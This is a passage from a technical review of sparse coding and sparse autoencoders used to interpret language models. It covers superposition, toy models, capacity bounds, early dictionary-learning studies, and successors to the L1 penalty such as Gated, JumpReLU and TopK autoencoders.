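Le and colleagues also used the network as a starting point for supervised training, a procedure called unsupervised pre-training. They added classifiers on top and trained everything on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The resulting network sorted images into about 22,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights, so pre-training on unlabelled data contributed 2.2 of the 6.5 points of improvement.

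### Why supervised training took over

In 2012, Krizhevsky and co-authors reduced the best error rate on a 1,000-category version of ImageNet from 26.1% to 15.3% with a supervised convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) list this among the field's recent breakthroughs in *Representation Learning*. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) puts the improvement from supervised deep networks at 30% to 50% on difficult tests in speech and object recognition, and notes that the results were especially clear with a lot of labelled data.

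Labels help when the goal is classification, because training adjusts all of a supervised network's features to predict the label. The network can then discard irrelevant details, such as the grass behind a dog. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, and its training objective counts errors in the grass as much as errors in the dog.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) notes that the best networks no longer needed pre-training, but reviews evidence that it still made training easier and improved results on new data. In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) varied the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images and compared pre-training with newer techniques for supervised networks. Pre-training helped when unlabelled images far outnumbered labelled ones, but made results worse when the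 ratio was low. This fits the results on Caltech 101, where sparse coding had its clearest advantage with only 30 labels per class.

This research did pay some attention to explanation. Bengio and colleagues wanted representations that separate the underlying factors behind the data, and they list sparsity among the general assumptions that might help. But they also wanted representations that make it easier to build classifiers and other predictors, and that was the goal researchers could measure. Once supervised networks predicted better, researchers had little reason to keep training sparse autoencoders for images. That comparison left open whether a sparse code could describe its inputs in parts that a person would recognize.

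## Why were dictionaries turned on the inside of language models?

Researchers who worked on text wanted sparse codes because their vectors were hard to read. Since about 2013, many had represented each word as a vector of a few hundred numbers, trained so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Some directions had an obvious meaning. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". But the individual numbers in a word's vector meant nothing to a reader. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is to be expected. Applying a random linear transformation to all the vectors, then undoing it in the next step of the model, would change every number without changing the model's behavior.

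### Sparse codes for words

Faruqui and co-authors (2015) learned an overcomplete dictionary for word vectors that others had trained, using squared error and an L1 penalty. To test whether the new codes were easier to interpret, they showed people the words with the highest values on one coordinate, plus one word that didn't belong, and asked them to identify the intruder. People did better with the sparse codes than with the original vectors.

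Arora and co-authors (2018) argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses, such as the garment and the drawn match, would have had on their own. To test this, they replaced two unrelated words with a single made-up word throughout a body of text and retrained the vectors. The new word's vector lay close to a weighted sum of the two old ones. They then used K-SVD to learn about 2,000 atoms and described each real word with at most five of them. The atoms mostly stood for topics, and those used for a given word often matched its senses.

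SPINE (Subramanian and co-authors, 2018) used an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units for the same purpose. Like Ng's lecture notes, it penalized each unit's average activation over the dataset. It also penalized activations that were neither close to 0 nor close to 1. This second penalty prevents a unit from counting as sparse by outputting 0.05 on every input, as it could in Ng's version.

In all of this work, each word has one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. A transformer computes a new vector for each token based on its context. Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun (2021) learned a dictionary for these vectors in BERT, a language model from Google. They used a single dictionary for all layers of the residual stream, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Some atoms were active for one sense of an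 ambiguous word, and others for a grammatical pattern or a type of passage. The atoms for word senses were most active in the early layers, and the more abstract ones appeared in later layers.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Another group of researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, which in a transformer are usually the hidden units of an MLP block. Neurons are special directions, unlike the coordinates of a word vector, because the network applies its activation function to each one separately. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists the advantages of studying a neural network rather than a brain: researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response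 to any input.

Many neurons turned out to have no single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that the features must be unrelated, since a neuron that responds to several breeds of dog would not be puzzling.

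One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can store more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The features can't all have their own neuron, so some neurons help represent several. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because, although only n directions can be at right angles to each other in n dimensions, the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of superposition to studies of word vectors, including the one by Arora and co-authors, and credits Olah and co-authors with developing it into a hypothesis about networks in 2020.

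However, polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for superposition, because they can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if a network stores two features at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, both neurons will respond to both features. Bricken and colleagues found a second cause when they tried to build language models without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

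They explain this result with a model that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among the other three the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce readable language models, and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary ones.

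### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can learn superposition at all. They trained very small networks on artificial data, in which each input is a list a of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector x with only n numbers, where n is less than m, and then tries to recover the list:

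x = Da

â = ReLU(Dᵀx + c)

Each column of D is the direction that represents one feature, and c holds one constant per feature. Training minimizes the average of

Σ Iᵢ(aᵢ − âᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This is a sparse autoencoder turned inside out, with the sparse codes at the two ends and the short vector in the middle.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance, what it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

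In a regular pentagon with arms of length one, a feature with a value of 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. These false readings are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones without changing the correct reading, and adding a negative constant before the ReLU can remove the small positive ones. Without the ReLU, the network stores only the n most important features, however sparse they are, much as principal components analysis would.

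The case of two equally important features and one dimension can be worked out by hand. The network can store the first feature and always guess the average for the second, or it can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that x = a₁ − a₂. The second option recovers both features perfectly unless they are active together. If both equal 1, x is 0 and the network loses both.

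| How often each feature is active | Loss from storing one | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

If p is the probability that a feature is active, the loss is p/3 − p²/4 if the model stores one feature and p²/3 if it stores both. Storing both gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Sparsity favors storing both because a stored feature reduces the loss whenever it is active, while interference adds to the loss only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The best solution changes abruptly at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues saw such jumps in trained networks and compared them to phase changes in physics.

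In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to the toy model, and say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, but the researchers designed the data to have sparse, mostly independent features.

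One of their results limits what any dictionary can recover. When two features always occurred together and the network was short of dimensions, it stored a single direction for their sum and dropped the difference between them. A dictionary learned from that network's activations could therefore recover only the merged feature.

### Reading a network as a dictionary problem

In the toy model, the researchers chose the features and could look up each one's direction in D. In a language model, they can observe only the activation x. If x is a sum of unknown directions with unknown sparse coefficients, finding both is the dictionary-learning problem that Olshausen and Field posed for photographs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls dictionary learning the natural approach for anyone who accepts these ideas. Superposition also implies that the dictionary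 must be overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than x has dimensions. Principal component analysis returns at most one direction per dimension, so it would miss some features.

This reasoning needs two premises about language models. The first is that features are directions, and that a feature's strength is the length of its contribution along its direction. Arithmetic on word vectors supports this. The structure of the network does too, because the next layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron there can detect a feature stored as a direction in a single step. But *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* starts from a different geometry, and later researchers found features that don't seem to fit on a single line.

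The second premise is that features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues argue that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and aren't part of a clause about music. Sparsity is plausible for such specific features, but less obvious for a feature like grammatical number, which matters for a large share of words.

It is also unclear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues want a definition that includes "cat" and "car" but excludes the mixture "cat plus car". They provisionally define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Researchers can't use this definition to check the latents they find in an existing network, because it refers to a larger network that nobody has trained.

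### How many features could fit?

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature can be read back by taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. They ask how many dimensions n a layer needs for m features if up to k can be active at once.

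The classical result on recovering sparse codes by minimizing L1 is that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any method of reading is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that if each feature must be readable with a weighted sum, k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, and at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary.

The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses the same bound on false matches as the earlier guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit. If directions of length one overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features with values of at most 1 shift any reading by less than ε. Random directions for m features have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions, n, reaches about 4k² ln(m)/ε². With a million features, five active at a time and a permitted error of 0.5, n is about 5,500. Doubling the number of features raises n to only 5,800, while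 doubling the number active at a time raises it to 22,000.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because a feature's reading weights can differ from its direction. The proof uses a table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature. In n dimensions this table has rank at most n, and a low-rank table with values near 1 on the diagonal can't have tiny values everywhere else. Garg and colleagues apply this fact to every large subset of the features, and use a theorem about graphs to show that at least one reading must respond noticeably to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so the errors add up when those k features are active together.

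Adding a constant and a ReLU to the reading doesn't change the lower bound, so it also applies to the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder and to a single neuron in the next layer. The bound assumes a strict requirement, that the reading must work for every combination of k features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) uses other criteria for recovery and finds a capacity that grows exponentially with n/k, compared with n/k² for the construction of Garg and colleagues.

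These results make superposition more plausible by showing that there is enough room for it, but they don't show that trained networks use that room. Garg and colleagues also note that a layer with n neurons computes only n weighted sums, so the next layer can't read an exponential number of features one by one.

In one surprising construction, every feature's reading weights are almost perpendicular to its own direction, while the directions of different features are almost parallel. This cannot happen when all vectors are limited to length one, and each feature's reading weights then nearly match its direction. The result matters for sparse autoencoders because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, and researchers had been unsure which one was the feature.

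### First test: features that were known in advance

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published an interim report in December 2022, three months after the paper on toy models. They generated vectors of 256 numbers, each the sum of about five directions from a set of 512. They then used the vectors, but not the true directions, to train autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Finally, they found the atom most similar to each true direction and averaged the cosine similarities.

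The average came close to 1, meaning the autoencoder had recovered nearly all the directions, only when the penalty weight was suitable and there were enough latents. Nobody knows how many features to expect in a language model, so they looked for signs of a good setting that don't require knowing that number, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Their first results on a small language model were much less clear than those on artificial data.

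The data fitted the method's assumptions exactly, as in Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images. The experiment showed that a plain autoencoder could undo this kind of superposition, and it led directly to the first of two larger studies that appeared in autumn 2023.

### Two studies of real language models

Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained their own one-layer transformer because they considered it the simplest language model that nobody understood. Both groups used the standard objective of squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.

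| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, with 512 or 1,024 numbers | 512 neurons of the MLP block |
| Number of latents | Half to eight times the length of the activation | 512 to 131,072, mostly 4,096 |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
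| Encoder weights | The atoms themselves | Learned separately from the atoms |

Cunningham and colleagues used the atoms as encoder weights because they expected the same direction to detect a feature and represent it. This also halved memory use, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method worked less well on MLP activations. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active often enough to score. Bricken and colleagues also had dead latents and reset them during training.

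### Can the latents be described in words?

To score thousands of latents, Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons. GPT-4 described each latent from five text fragments, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. O'Neill and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-2.

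The first five latents in one dictionary show how mixed the results were:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The comparison with other directions was more favourable to the latents. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents from each layer of Pythia-70M and the same number of single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the last layer they had hardly any advantage. Later layers may contain features that are easier to recognize by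 their effect on the output, which the procedure ignores, than by the text that activates them.

A good average score doesn't show that the dictionary has undone superposition. Dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones, even though a dictionary that small can't list more features than there are dimensions. More recently, Shi and colleagues reported that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several similar tests.

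Bricken and colleagues asked a human rater to score the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which were which, and the latents scored much higher. The latents also scored higher on an automated test like the one Cunningham and colleagues used.

They also examined a few latents in detail without needing a language model to judge them. One latent responds to Arabic script, which can be recognized from the characters. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. None of the 512 neurons responds specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's atom gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1.

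Bricken and colleagues say they picked these latents because they were easy to analyse. The Arabic latent shows that a dictionary can contain something not visible in any single neuron, but it isn't typical.

### Does the model use them?

A latent might reflect a pattern in the training text that the model never uses, so both groups changed latents and observed the model's output. These tests are independent of the autoencoder's training, which uses only activations and not the model's predictions.

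Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero wherever it was active. The model then gave lower probabilities to the correct Arabic characters, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. In the opposite test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model produced text in Arabic script instead of continuing the sequence.

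Cunningham and colleagues found a latent in Pythia that was active on certain apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if it helps the model complete "let's" or a possessive.

They also tested a whole behaviour. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should continue with "Bob". If Vanessa replaces Bob, it should continue with "Vanessa". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on both versions and recorded the latents at layer 11. They then ran the first version again, but changed some latents to their values from the second. Changing a latent with atom d from its original value a to its value ā in the Vanessa sentence adds (ā − a)d to the residual stream.

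They ranked the latents by how much each change helped, and measured how close the output came to the model's output for the Vanessa sentence. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer changes than principal components to get equally close, and the changes were smaller in total. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from using an autoencoder. But the sparsest dictionaries never got as close as the others, however many latents the researchers changed, because their reconstructions had lost too much information.

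### How much the dictionaries missed

That loss was large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens. The autoencoder had therefore left out information that was important to the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues claimed only that their latents explained a non-trivial part of the MLP layer.

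Neither study found a natural size for a dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues hoped to find a sharp bend in a plot of reconstruction error against the number of active latents, which would have pointed to a best setting. The curve was smooth, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, and larger dictionaries often used several latents where a smaller one used one. Even among the 4,096 latents they studied most closely, several respond to Arabic script. The main one does not activate on some examples of the prefix "al-", where another activates instead.

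The models were also tiny. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP block affects the output almost linearly, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this may make linear features more likely than in deeper models. The Pythia results only partly address this worry, since Pythia-70M has just six layers.

Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is composed of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description. Their main evidence for the first view came from a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point. Its dictionary also contained a latent for Arabic script, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first transformer's latent. This makes it unlikely that the latent was an accident of one training run. But both transformers were trained on the same text, so the match could come from a regularity in the text that any reasonable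 dictionary would pick up.

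## Why did the L1 penalty give way to other ways of enforcing sparsity?

Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. both used L1 as a trainable stand-in for L0. But L1 grows with the size of each coefficient, so it shrinks even coefficients that are already correct. This shrinkage accounts for some of the information missing from the two groups' reconstructions.

### How the penalty biases a code

Take a single atom of length one and an input that lies a distance x along it. The coefficient a should equal x, but with an L1 penalty, training minimizes

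½(x − a)² + λa

The slope of this cost with respect to a is a − x + λ, which is zero at

a = x − λ

An L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients of active latents. For a single latent with a positive true value x, the coefficient a that minimizes ½(x − a)² + λ|a| is x − λ, or zero if x is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, a true value of 2 comes out as 1.5, because the loss there is 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875, compared with 0 + 1 = 1 at the correct value. The code is no sparser as a result, since one latent is active either way. Without the factor of ½, the shrinkage is half as large for a given λ, so *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a true value of 1 that becomes ½ at λ = 1.

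A smaller λ would reduce the bias, but more weak activations would stay non-zero, because λ is also the cut-off below which a coefficient becomes zero. An L0 penalty avoids this problem by adding λ to the loss for each non-zero coefficient, whatever its size. The loss is then lowest either at a = x, where it is λ, or at a = 0, where it is ½x². The latent should therefore be active when x is above √(2λ), with a coefficient of exactly x. At λ = 0.125 the cut-off is 0.5, as before, but a true value of 2 stays 2. The replacements for L1 get this behaviour in different ways.

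Trained autoencoders also shrink their reconstructions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculated how much rescaling would make an autoencoder's reconstructions best fit the activations. On a one-layer language model, L1 autoencoders produced reconstructions that were too short, increasingly so as λ rose.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty by lengthening the atoms, which doesn't make the code sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by rescaling every atom to length one after each training step. Conerly and co-authors later multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so the atoms can have any length.

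### Gated autoencoders

In an L1 autoencoder, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two numbers and penalizes only the one that decides whether the latent is active. For latent i, with encoder weights wᵢ,

gᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

aᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ wᵢ · (x − b) + mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Both lines use the same weights. Only the scale sᵢ and the constants cᵢ and mᵢ differ, so the gate adds just two parameters per latent. Training minimizes

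‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂ᵍ‖²

where x̂ᵍ is a second reconstruction that uses ReLU(gᵢ) as the coefficients. This last term is necessary because the gate is a step with no slope, so the ordinary reconstruction error can't tell the gate when to open. With only the penalty acting on them, the gates would tend to close. The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which keeps the bias of the L1 penalty away from the atoms.

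The extra decoding step increases training compute by up to 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated autoencoders with L1 autoencoders that had 50% more latents. They used the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B, and measured how much of a model's performance remained when the reconstruction replaced the activation. At many places in these models, the Gated version preserved the same performance with half as many active latents.

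Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and constant for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of this improvement. The L1 penalty had therefore also led to worse encoder directions and atoms, which rescaling could not fix.

### JumpReLU and the slope of a step

With shared weights, a Gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder with a different activation function:

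JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent in this encoder has its own threshold θ. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained it directly on squared error plus λ · L0, without L1 or a second reconstruction.

For a single input, a tiny change in θ almost never changes the code, so the loss has no slope there. But the average loss over many inputs does have one. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off for the few inputs whose weighted sum z lies just above it. Each of these inputs saves λ but usually has a larger reconstruction error. The slope is the average difference between these two effects, multiplied by how densely inputs are packed around the threshold. For a batch of N inputs, the estimate is

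(1/(Nε)) Σ [2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂) − λ]

The sum covers only inputs whose z lies within a narrow window of width ε around θᵢ. The product dᵢ · (x − x̂) measures how much of the residual lies along atom i. If keeping the latent on reduces the error by less than λ on average, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold.

In practice, the software assigns the step a made-up slope inside the window, which is called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this gives exactly the estimate above. They used ε = 0.001 on normalized activations, since a very narrow window makes the estimate noisy and a wide one makes it biased. The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, while the encoder weights and atoms learn from the reconstruction error alone.

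"Jumping Ahead" tested dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, each trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU autoencoders damaged the model's predictions less than Gated autoencoders did. They also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents.

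### Choosing the number of active latents directly

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. They applied Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder to language models:

a = TopK(W(x − b))

TopK has no penalty pushing down the k coefficients it keeps, so they should not shrink. Gao and colleagues tested this by holding the chosen latents and the atoms fixed and searching for coefficients that reconstructed the input better. In L1 autoencoders, these were larger on average than the original coefficients, while in TopK autoencoders the changes were smaller and went equally in both directions.

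With 32,768 latents and equal L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 autoencoders and about as well as Gated ones. Its advantage over L1 grew with dictionary size. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. The activation function alone doesn't explain JumpReLU's performance, because ProLU, an earlier method with the same function, did worse than TopK in Gao and colleagues' tests. ProLU used an L1 penalty and a different substitute for the missing gradient than JumpReLU did.

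TopK autoencoders also adapt to the k used in training. Keeping slightly more than k latents active after training still improves the reconstruction, but keeping many more makes it much worse. Gao and colleagues fixed this by adding a second reconstruction error, computed with 4k active latents, to the training loss. This made reconstruction at k slightly less accurate.

They also acknowledged that using exactly k latents for every token is probably not optimal. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch instead. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across the batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. With their batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, it keeps 131,072 activations. During training, an input's code therefore depends on the rest of its batch. To remove this dependence, they switch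 after training to a fixed threshold, the same for all latents. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept.

The trained autoencoder activated a single latent on some inputs, mainly the marker that opens each text, and more than 80 on others. At equal average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK also always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at k = 16, the sparsest setting.

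Bussmann and colleagues consider it an advantage that the researcher can choose the average L0, whereas JumpReLU requires trying several values of λ. *Jumping Ahead* had already described a way to avoid this by replacing the L0 penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)².

### Four codes from the same numbers

Suppose an encoder with five latents computes the weighted sums in the first row of the table for two inputs, which form a batch. The JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and k is 2.

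| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.2, −0.4, 0.1, 1.5, −0.2 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0.1, 1.5, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0 |
| TopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 1.5, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.5, 0 |

ReLU keeps every positive value, however small. An L1 autoencoder can remove the small values by lowering its constants, but that also lowers the 2.0. Each of the other three functions uses a different rule for which values to keep, and leaves those values unchanged.

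TopK assumes every input has the same number of active parts, so it has to give input B a second latent even though the best candidate is only 0.2. BatchTopK assumes only that the average number is fixed, so it can give three latents to A and one to B. However, it compares activations of different latents on a single scale. JumpReLU assumes each latent has its own threshold, which is the same for every input. It keeps the third latent at 0.3 and drops the second at 0.9, which is right if 0.9 is typical noise for the second latent and 0.3 is a clear signal for the third.

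*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK and BatchTopK can both be written as a penalty on active latents. TopK sets a separate penalty weight for each input, while BatchTopK uses one weight for the whole batch. The paper also shows that BatchTopK treats the codes of different tokens as independent, although neighbouring tokens in a text are related.

### Dead latents

None of these functions guarantees that every latent will be used. A latent that never activates still gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues trained 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small without countermeasures, up to 90% of them ended up inactive.

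Latents can be dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same autoencoder and settings produced almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The paper attributes the difference to outliers in the activations. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, a single statistic predicted how many latents would be dead at the start, with rank correlations of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

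A two-number example shows how a large value can have this effect. Suppose every activation is close to (100, y), where y varies between −1 and 1 and carries all the information. A latent with encoder weights (−0.6, 0.8) has a weighted sum of about −60 on every input, so ReLU always sets it to zero. A latent with weights (0.6, 0.8) gets about 60, but it always ranks below one with weights (1, 0), which gets 100. Subtracting the average activation first would solve the problem here, because the large value never changes.

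Researchers use three main remedies:

- **Resampling** gives dead latents new weights during training, as Bricken and colleagues did. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a recent schedule for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 1,024 latents. Every 10 passes through the data, starting at pass 20, it resamples latents that were inactive during the previous pass, up to 2% of the dictionary at a time.
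- **An auxiliary loss** gives dead latents a task. Gao and colleagues flag a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. They then use the 512 dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, and add the result to the loss with a weight of 1/32. This costs about 10% more computation.
- **Matched initialization** starts each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its atom, so that it responds to inputs its atom can help rebuild. The two sets of weights can then move apart during training.

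Gao and colleagues credit the auxiliary loss and matched initialization with most of their reduction in dead latents. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents even without resampling, and Gated autoencoders no longer needed resampling once the penalty accounted for the atoms' lengths.

The number of active latents, k, also affects how many latents are dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings for medical search. Without an auxiliary loss, an average of 2,713 latents were dead at k = 64 and 374 at k = 256. The auxiliary loss reduced the average at k = 64 to 38 ± 116 over three runs.

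These remedies can fail at very low L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data, found that the number of dead latents rose at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss, both for BatchTopK and for Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Many of these latents still activated, but too rarely to count as alive. Resampled latents that have thresholds may also need those thresholds reset. In one set of experiments on the language model SmolLM3-3B, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that training stayed stable in every run with this reset and became at least partly unstable in every run without it.

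### Scoring by direction instead of length

All the encoders so far begin with a weighted sum, which equals the length of the latent's weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. Doubling the length of an activation vector therefore doubles the sum. But most current transformers use RMSNorm to rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each module, so the original length has little effect on what the module computes. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) found that swapping the directions of two tokens' activations changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

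They replaced the weighted sum with

sᵢ = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, wᵢ) + cᵢ

Here x is the activation minus the decoder's offset, and a and b are learned numbers, unrelated to the code and offset above. The score is an ordinary weighted sum, up to a common scale, when a = 1, and it depends only on the direction of x when a = 0.

Suppose a latent has a cosine of 0.3 with a token of length 10 and 0.9 with a token of length 2. The weighted sums are 3 and 1.8, so BatchTopK would favour the longer token, even though it matches the latent poorly. If length is raised to the power a = 0.26, the scores become 0.55 and 1.08 (leaving out the constants), and the better-matched token scores higher. Training arrived at 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent. When each latent had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. However, all the exponents started at zero, so these values are weaker evidence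 against the weighted sum than they would be if training had started from a = 1.

Naihin and Stambler compared BatchTopK autoencoders, each with 65,536 latents, on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. They averaged each result over three training runs.

| | Weighted sum | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, own exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Accuracy of single-latent classifiers | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |

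The classifiers used eight datasets from SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Cosine scoring with separate exponents did better on seven of them, but the weighted sum was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment. There was also a gain of 5 to 7 points with ordinary TopK, so competition between tokens in a batch can't be the whole explanation.

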